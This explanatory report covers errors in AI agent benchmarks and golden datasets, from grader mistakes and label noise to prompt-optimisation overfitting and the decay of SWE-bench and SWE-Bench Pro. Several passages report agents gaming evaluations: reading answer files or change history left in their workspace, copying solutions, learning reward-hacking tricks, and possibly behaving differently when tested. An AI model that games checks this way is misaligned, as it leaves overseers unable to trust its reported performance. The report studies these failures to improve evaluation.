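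For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), reviewers reread every failure by GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks under four settings. The agent had up to 15 or 25 steps, with or without written guidance about the site. It had a structured memory in all four settings.

| Setting | Passes by the official grader | Passes after review | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
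| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

By the official scores, the agent without guidance completed six fewer tasks when it was allowed ten extra steps. After review, the difference is one task. Some agents had reached the right result and then carried on, or had given a correct answer in a format the grader rejected, and errors like these can easily be more common in one setting than another. A team that trusted the official scores might have lowered the step limit for no good reason.

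The six-task gap was small enough to be due to chance even before the review. Guidance also raised the reviewed scores in both comparisons, but neither gain was statistically significant. With 25 steps, for example, 20 tasks succeeded only with guidance and 14 only without it. Correcting the verdicts removes one source of error but does not reduce the sampling error.

Nobody reread the passes in either audit, so neither can find a false acceptance, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Corrected scores can therefore only go up. Suppose the shop's official score is 80%, with 160 passes and 40 failures. Staff reread the failures, find six false rejections and raise the score to 83%. If ten of the 160 passes were also wrong, the true score is 156 out of 200, or 78%, and the correction has made the score less accurate. Staff could have avoided this by also rereading a random sample of the passes.

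### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked in its *Research Update* whether code that passed a project's tests was good enough for the project to accept. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found that none could be accepted without changes. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests for the new code, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

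This was a small study with one model, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. In a larger successor, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models and 47 of the benchmark's reference solutions, which people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

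The maintainers accepted only 68% of those reference solutions. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste or changing standards, so METR used 68% as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. The models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from 47 solutions, and METR's intervals don't include that uncertainty.

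Style explains only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem. Only the second kind are strictly false acceptances, since the tests weren't meant to measure style. Reading a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues" overlooks both kinds of rejection.

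METR also checked whether the tests had rejected changes that maintainers would accept. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere up to about 18%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can be too strict when they are written for one particular change, because they may reject other valid solutions.

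METR cautions that the results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be different for current models.

These results are consistent with the audits of web agents. A grader that matches exact strings tends to reject good work, and a test suite that covers only one behaviour tends to accept bad work. A team therefore can't assume its score is too low or too high until someone has reread both passes and failures from its own grader.

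### Using models to find the defects

Rereading agents' attempts takes people a long time, and some faults are visible without running an agent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses a language model to check for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment.

Tu and colleagues tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. BenchGuard flagged 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. Another task asked for drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grading script looked for their ordinary names. An expert who read only one of the mismatched parts would probably see nothing wrong. Tu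 and colleagues also suggest that people who write a solution stop noticing the choices they made in it, so they leave those choices out of the instructions.

The 12 confirmed defects show that the method finds real faults, but not what share of them it finds, because the list includes only defects the audit found. A second test measures that share better. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues exactly (83.3%) for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. This test still leaves out any defect that both the experts and the models missed.

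The models also produced many reports that matched no expert revision. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 of these and found that most were warnings, conventions or minor clarifications. Only 24 looked like strong candidates for real defects, and removing duplicates left five groups. One group concerned a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which all five models had noticed but the experts had missed. Someone has to sort the reports to find such defects, but here it took less than an hour.

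*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its auditor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 20.6% in agent tasks and 42.2% in safety and alignment.

These are silver labels, and nobody checked most of them. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, an earlier version of Claude found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. When people reviewed its 11 findings on seven other tasks, they fully upheld eight. The true share of defective tasks could therefore be well below 25.7%, or above it if the auditor misses faults as often as it did on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing the flagged tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 raised average scores by 9.6% and changed how some models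 ranked. The higher scores are weak evidence that the tasks were defective, because removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise scores.

Results from many models can also help identify suspicious items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses a technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together. It flags items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The builder of a public benchmark could use this method, but a team with one agent couldn't because it requires results from many models.

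### Rankings and levels

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which system is better, and the oldest evidence on that question is encouraging. Ellen Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied the collections that NIST, the US standards institute, uses to compare search engines. People judging which documents were relevant to the same queries disagreed substantially, yet the search engines ranked in nearly the same order whichever person's judgments she used.

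*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from Voorhees's study and repeats her experiment on a collection from 2019. In Voorhees's study, the overlap between the documents two people judged relevant was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between the system rankings based on different people's judgments, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.890, which means that about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order. In the new study, eight researchers rejudged documents for short queries with no further description. The overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.897.

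The rankings were stable because the disagreements didn't favour any system. In terms of the formula for broken items, w was about the same for all of them, and averaging over many queries removed most of the remaining differences. But Parry and colleagues found that some systems built on large language models, or trained on their output, fell sharply in the ranking under the new judgments. They suspect that years of development against the same collection have fitted systems to the opinions of its original judges. A high tau can also hide changes at the top, where the systems are closest together and most people look.

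In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. They used software to flag doubtful labels, then asked five crowd workers about each flagged item they checked. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two image sets they studied in detail.

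Larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the mislabelled items when judged by the corrected labels. No answers had leaked; the larger models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes from training data. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if mislabelled items became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

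Both outcomes appear in recent work on policy-based tasks, which are the closest public equivalent to the shop's refunds. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine benchmarks, then regraded saved answers from three models on some of them, changing only the reference answers or the grader.

| Benchmark and correction | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
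| Tax returns (300): restore a missing rule in the reference answers | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| Tax questions (96): fix how the grader reads numbers | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |

On the tax returns, the program that produced the reference answers did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a line came out negative. Fixing this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. All three models scored higher and their order stayed the same, although Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 returns to four. On the tax questions, the grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this moved Luna from a narrow first place to last, but with 87 to 91 correct answers each, the three models are too close for either order to mean much.

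A third correction lowered scores. In ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents, the grader left out any question for which it received no usable answer, instead of marking it wrong. This happened with 53 of Gemma's 285 questions. Counting them as failures cut Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2% and turned a near tie with Haiku into an 11-point gap.

Xiao and Cai chose which benchmarks and cases to examine, and had no domain experts, so their results don't give an error rate for any whole benchmark. They also found false acceptances by writing replies themselves. In a task about equipment budgets, for example, a reply with the right total but the wrong conclusion about whether the budget was sufficient got full marks. This proves that the grader can accept a wrong reply, but not that it has accepted one from an agent.

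The evidence suggests that errors in a reference set nearly always raise or lower scores, but change the ranking mainly when the systems are close or differ in kind. Voorhees could rely on her rankings because assessors' disagreements were spread across all the systems. The shop can be less confident in its ranking if one of its two agents comes from a company that trained on similar public tasks, or if that agent writes in a style the grader tends to reject. Errors can also hide a real difference, as they did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks.

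The shop in the opening example can decide between the two agents without rechecking all 200 cases. Its staff can start with the 28 that only one agent passed, since these account for the whole gap. They should recheck them without knowing which agent made which attempt. They should then recheck a random sample of the cases that both agents passed or both failed, because a wrong verdict for one agent there would have hidden a difference. If six of the 18 cases that only the first agent passed turn out to be failures and the other verdicts hold, its lead falls from eight cases to two.

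## Training and tuning agents on golden data

After choosing an agent, the shop can use labelled cases to improve it. Four common methods each need a different part of the case.

| Method | Part of the item it uses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Reference solution | The model's weights |
| Prompt improvement | Answer or rubric, plus any written reasons | The agent's instructions |
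| Reward model | People's verdicts on recorded attempts | A separate scoring model, then the agent |
| Reinforcement learning | Expected outcome or rubric | The model's weights |

### Imitating reference solutions

In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce worked answers. For item 87, the cracked kettle, the worked answer is the full trajectory of a good attempt. At each step, the training program measures how probable the model considers the recorded next action. It then adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to make that action more probable, which reduces:

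loss = −Σ log P(recorded action at step t | everything before step t)

The expected outcome alone isn't enough for this method, because it doesn't contain the steps.

Adding written reasons to the examples can make them more useful. *Regularization Through Reasoning* trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, using 10,000 examples from each of six datasets. Adding an explanation to each rating reduced the model's error in all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality. But some kinds of random word sequence also helped, so the reasoning in the explanations can't be the only cause. Other models supplied all the ratings, so the study measured how well one model learned to imitate others.

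Models trained by imitation also copy faults in the examples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with faulty graders. In one of them, by Khalifa and others, six models imitated recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained tricks for raising the score without doing the task. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began using such tricks within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the imitation stage also learned such tricks, but their real performance only stopped improving. These numbers are too small to show how much the bad examples contributed. Still, a simple remedy is to train only on attempts that truly succeeded, whatever score the grader gave them.

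### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt improvement changes a model's instructions without changing the model itself. The DSPy framework includes several programs for this, including GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

1. GEPA runs the agent on a few training items.
2. A grader scores each attempt and adds written feedback, such as the criterion that the agent failed.
3. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, then rewrites part of the prompt.
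4. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few items. If the score rises, it runs the prompt on a separate selection set.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that do best on at least one item, so it can keep a prompt that handles one unusual case well. The feedback can include gold answers, failed tests and labellers' explanations. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

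*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. It used 24 training tasks, 24 selection tasks and 500 held-out tasks on topics absent from the other two sets. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the selection tasks but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the held-out tasks.

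Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on new topics. The memorised answers apparently did not raise the score, so they don't seem to explain the gap. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to choosing among prompts based on a noisy judge's scores on a few items.

They also varied the feedback. The held-out reward rose by 0.075 when GEPA received separate comments on each criterion, and fell by 0.021 when it received a single number. Each figure averages only two runs, but the direction makes sense, since the rewriting model can't diagnose a failure from a score alone. If the shop plans to tune its agent, its labellers should write down why they marked an attempt as failed.

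### Learning a reward from human verdicts

People can't judge the many thousands of attempts that an agent makes during training. A reward model is a model that developers train to predict their verdicts. The training data are recorded attempts with human labels, often pairs in which a person chose the better attempt. The model gives each attempt a score r, and training adjusts it so that the following formula fits the recorded choices:

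P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the agent to produce attempts with high scores.

The scores are least reliable for attempts unlike the labelled ones, and training pushes the agent towards any attempts that score well, even unfamiliar ones. Experiments with reward models for mathematics show the danger. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, which suggests that it had partly learned a style. In another, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% while it trained against a reward model that scores reasoning steps.

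### Reinforcement learning against answers and rubrics

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each item several times and a grader scores the attempts. Nobody has to supply a reference solution, so the agent can find its own route. A widely used method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same item:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

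If the agent attempts item 87 eight times and passes twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns only from items it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

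*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) applies this method to a simulated customer support organisation with 23 tools. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for the task. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. The paper attributes the gain to the experts' criteria and the variety and realism of the tasks, but the gain alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

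The rubric itself can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on rubrics applied by a strong judge. Judges who did not use the rubrics still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge would not have helped, because the criteria were at fault.

### Why a team needs three sets of items

The agent or optimiser learns from training items. The team uses development items to choose among versions and held-out items to measure the final version. As when tuning a judge, similar cases should stay in the same set, so Lumer and colleagues divided their cases by topic.

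Improving a prompt takes few examples, so the shop might use 40 of its 200 cases for training, 40 for development and 120 for held-out testing. If the agent passes 80% of the 120, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

Development items need a set of their own because choosing the prompt that scores best on them is a way of fitting to them. Suppose the shop writes 50 prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, and scores them all on the same 100 items. If every result were independent, each score would typically be off by about four points, and the best of the 50 would score about 88%. In practice, some items are easy for every prompt and some are impossible. Suppose all the prompts pass 70 of the items, all fail 10, and each has an even chance on each of the other 20. The best prompt would still score about 85%, but it would average 80% on new items.

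Repeating the choice makes this worse. Each time the team keeps the best-scoring version, that score is partly luck on those particular items, and later versions have to beat an inflated score. After enough rounds, the scores no longer show how good the agent is, even though nobody trained on the items. Held-out items become development items once the team changes the agent in response to them, just as the half of a golden set reserved for measuring a judge does when the team changes the judge in response to it.

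In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set. When that set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

GEPA had the same problem. With 16 selection items, its reported gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Enlarging the set did not increase GEPA's real gain, partly because a small set left more of the budget for trying new prompts. MIPROv2, another optimiser in DSPy, found better prompts for that task with the larger set. A small development set may therefore be enough to find a better prompt but not to measure the improvement accurately.

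Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on items not used in the selection. With 64 such items, the reported gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about six points.

A prompt's performance on the items used to tune it can differ from its performance on new items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning items and 5.2 on test items. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out items.

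Luck can also mislead a team that searches its rejected prompts for one it should have kept. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) ran this search on 152 candidates from 12 runs. The best rejected prompts seemed to score 0.021 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the prompts the optimiser returned. After a correction for having picked the best, the difference was −0.001.

### How much label error training can tolerate

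Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about the effect of wrong labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and randomly reversed some of the rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 20% of the groups of attempts, average performance stayed within one point of training without reversals. At 30% it stayed within about two points, and at 40% it fell sharply. They don't claim a general threshold, and their interval for the 20% setting includes a loss of almost three points.

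Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of wrong labels in training data. They examined a dataset behind earlier reports that models learn well even when every label is wrong, and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" labels were right. After they removed those labels, a model trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers. Even with only 10% wrong labels, the score was 1.5 points lower.

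They also tested the effect of labelling mistakes that people had made. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled items for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

The studies differ more in the kind of error than in the amount. When Plesner and colleagues reversed a group's rewards, every advantage in the group changed sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its size. They also drew new errors each time training returned to a problem, so the errors tended to cancel out. A wrong label in a golden set stays the same each time, so the agent learns the wrong answer to that item.

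Another problem with the wrong mathematics labels was that the same model had made those mistakes before training. It already tended to give those answers and received 149% more reward on them than on correct labels. The shop would face this risk if it trained a model on labels that the same model had drafted and staff had approved too readily.

Gupta and Joshi similarly reconcile most of the conflicting results by distinguishing random errors, which mostly slow learning, from false acceptances that the agent can learn to trigger, which are much worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds that noisy rewards mainly affect the speed of learning as long as they are informative on balance. In one arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the keyword "python" had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.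 If the shop's judge passed every attempt containing the words "the customer has confirmed", training would probably teach the agent to write those words.

So a team can't judge from the error rate alone whether its labels are good enough for training. The evidence favours correcting labels that are consistently wrong, and looking first for mistakes an agent could exploit.

### Optimisers that follow their judges

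A single type of wrong label can cause an optimiser to delete a rule from an agent's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running self-improving agents on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. A program that imported human feedback had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score.

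Wahi reports similar failures. In one, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults. In another, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases by reading answer files left in their workspace. Without the files, they scored 68.1%. An authoring mistake had made one case impossible to pass honestly, which exposed the cheating, and Wahi now plants such cases on purpose.

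Wahi concludes that a judge should advise but never decide. Mechanical checks can reject a change that the LLM reviewer approves, and the system reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. These checks stopped 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six changes that the reviewer approved lowered the agent's score, and one of them cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Wahi also acknowledges using a model to help set the standard in one benchmark. Senior engineers scored 15 of its 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39, so most of the benchmark is silver by this report's terms. Wahi explains that "the alternative was having no benchmark at all".

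The admission affects one of the paper's results. A judge's prompt matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. That is 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If the 15 were the human-scored directories, as seems likely, the change from human to model scores could also explain part of it.

The evidence that tuning improved the agents is also weak. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which Wahi considers unlikely to be coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one case.

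The case against giving judges the final say is still convincing, because the failures don't depend on the code benchmark. But mechanical checks don't remove the need for good labels. Deleting the tax rules raised the measured pass rate, so a mechanical check that reverses only changes that lower the pass rate would have kept the deletion.

### One-sided sets

Tuning an agent on a golden set can skew its behaviour even if every label is right. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own tests include questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple, but finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

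This happens because a crude rule can score as well as a good one. If 95 of the shop's 100 training cases call for a refund, an agent that refunds everybody scores 95%. Optimisation will favour it over an agent that reads the policy and decides correctly 94% of the time. But if 30% of real requests don't qualify for a refund, the first agent will be right only 70% of the time, while the second will still be right 94% of the time.

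A set made up mostly of forbidden requests could push an agent towards refusing everything, so the shop should report a separate score for each kind of case.

### From matching the set to doing what people want

If the shop avoids all these mistakes and its tuned agent passes all 120 held-out items, the shop may want to argue that the agent is aligned, meaning that the agent does what people want.

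1. The agent passes the held-out items.
2. A pass means that the agent did what the label prescribes.
3. The labels record what the shop wants.
4. What the shop wants is what people want.
5. The items represent the requests that the agent will receive.
6. The agent behaves with customers as it did in the test.
7. Therefore the agent does what people want.

When an agent passes, its score may be the highest of many partly by luck. This isn't a concern if the team used the held-out items only once, after making every choice. Even then, the sample size limits what the team can claim, because 120 passes out of 120 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.5%, or 250 failures in 10,000 requests.

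An agent can pass a test without behaving correctly, because the grader may be too lax or the agent may have found a shortcut. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the change history left over from earlier attempts. The best remedy is to start each attempt in a clean environment and have people reread a sample of the passes. These steps deal with faults that a careful reader can see in the record.

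A label records a decision about one case and may not capture what the shop wanted that decision to achieve. In the flight-booking example, the model followed the airline's written rules but defeated their purpose. The shop can state its aims in the policy and add cases where the wording and the aim conflict, but this works only for conflicts that somebody has thought of.

An agent that matches a shop's labels does what the shop wants, which may not be what people want. For example, a shop could label cases so that refunds are hard to get, and an agent that matched those labels perfectly would frustrate its customers. The shop could fairly defend the agent by saying that it is entitled to set its own policy within the law and that an agent should follow the business that runs it, but this wouldn't show that the agent does what people want.

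Random sampling and weighting work well for making the items in a golden dataset represent an agent's ordinary requests, but they can't cover a situation that has never come up, such as a product recall that brings in thousands of claims at once.

The hardest premise to defend is that the agent behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. An agent may pass the items because it has learned to apply the refund policy, or because it has learned to do whatever graders reward. These two agents behave alike in the test but may differ when no grader is present. Adding more golden items can't show which one we have, because every item is a test. The best defence is that people also judge employees by their record, and that applying the policy is the simplest explanation for success on varied, unseen cases. This seems reasonable for routine refunds, especially if staff also check a random sample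 of real conversations. It is weaker for an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

The shop can still defend the narrower claim that, on requests like those it sampled and under the current policy, the agent nearly always reaches the outcome the support lead would have chosen.

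## Keeping a reference set valid over time

A golden set can be valid when it is finished and misleading a year later, even if nobody has changed it. This can happen in five ways.

| Cause | What has changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Models have met the items or answers in training | Rises with no gain in skill |
| Scores near the ceiling | The best agents pass nearly every item that anyone could pass | Stops separating good agents from better ones |
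| Changed environment | Software, websites or dates that the items depend on | Usually falls |
| Changed rules or facts | The right answer | Favours agents that give the old answer |
| Changed users | The mix of requests | Stays put while real performance moves |

Contamination is mainly a risk for public sets, because developers train models on text and code from the internet. A company's private cases are safer, though they can leak if staff paste them into a chatbot whose provider trains on users' messages.

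Anthropic warns that when an agent already passes most items in a reference set, only the hardest remain, so a large improvement in ability can raise the score only slightly. For example, the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks.

Environments can change in ordinary ways, such as the start of a new year. According to its news log, Scale AI's coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* had outdated tests that required the year 2025. These tests would presumably reject correct code from 1 January 2026, and Scale AI removed them that February.

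A changed rule does more harm, because the old items then penalise the better agent. Suppose the travel company from the section on representativeness starts charging $25 for booking changes. An agent that reads the new policy and charges the fee will fail the old items, while one that ignores it will pass.

Changed users are the hardest to notice from the score. The travel company's traffic-weighted success rate was 84% when account deletions, which its agent handles worst, made up 5% of requests. Now suppose a data breach makes the news and many customers want their accounts deleted, so the mix becomes 40% refunds, 35% booking changes and 25% deletions:

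0.40 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 74%

Staff now have to step in on 2,600 of every 10,000 requests instead of 1,600, even though the agent hasn't changed and every label is still right. A team that keeps the old weights will go on reporting 84%. The team can fix this by updating the weights, which takes almost no work if the company already counts its requests by type. New weights can't account for types of request that are missing from the set, so somebody also has to read a sample of recent conversations to find them.

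### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks released in 2023, developed several of these problems in under three years. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees this text and the code as it was before the fix. The grader runs tests that should pass only if the agent has solved the problem, and others that check whether the rest of the software still works.

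Many of the SWE-bench tasks were unfair from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which someone asked about a setting that had no effect. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three labellers per task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue report was and how prone the tests were to rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from at least one labeller. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. OpenAI published all the labels and warned that models had probably already trained on the projects' code.

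Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the issue report. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the report. For example, one report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three bugs.

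Those 59.4% are 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. If no agent could pass the 82 honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Many flaws survived review by three labellers, each with a veto. Most of the original tasks were flawed, so even a low miss rate would leave many behind. If 1,240 of the 1,699 tasks were flawed and each labeller independently noticed a flaw 60% of the time, all three would miss about 6% of the flawed tasks, or roughly 80. The rating scales also didn't cover tests that were too lax, which labellers could mention only in a free-text field. The 2026 audit couldn't fill that gap because it included only tasks a model tended to fail.

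### The move to SWE-Bench Pro and back

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that are longer and come from more varied projects. When Pro launched, Scale Labs reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, but the best score on Pro was 23.3%. Broken tasks probably caused some of this drop, which Scale took at the time as a sign that Pro was harder and more realistic.

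The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center built its own setup for the benchmark and checked it by reproducing OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4.

Within months, Datacurve, a company that makes coding data, reviewed a sample of attempts and found wrong verdicts on about a third of them, VentureBeat reported. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to find fault. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company switched because some models had copied the solution from a project's change history.

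OpenAI's own audit came in July. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two separate reviews examined. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the program hadn't flagged. The Decoder reports that in one broken task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

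### What a score of 80.3% means if 30% of tasks are broken

The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or to about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are valid, so the top-scoring agent must have passed at least about 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones.

Putting these figures into the earlier formula for broken items gives:

0.803 = 0.70 × v + 0.30 × w

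Given the published score, the agent could have solved anywhere from 72% to 100% of the valid tasks. The figure is 72% if it passed all the broken tasks (w = 1) and 100% (v = 1) if it passed 34% of them.

Lax tests explain part of the surplus, because agents can still pass some broken tasks. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. They counted 482 valid tasks, so an agent that passed all of those and all 69 lax ones would reach 551. It would still need 36 passes on tasks with other faults to account for the whole surplus. The agent-assisted review found fewer broken tasks and fewer lax ones (4.1%), and the same calculation leaves 26 passes on tasks with other faults.

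Agents that passed those tasks met requirements that the instructions left out or contradicted. They may have inferred the requirements from the surrounding code, as an experienced programmer sometimes can, or they may have remembered the solution or looked it up. A passing score doesn't show whether an agent relied on skill or memory, and that difference matters most on broken tasks like these.

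### Outside replies

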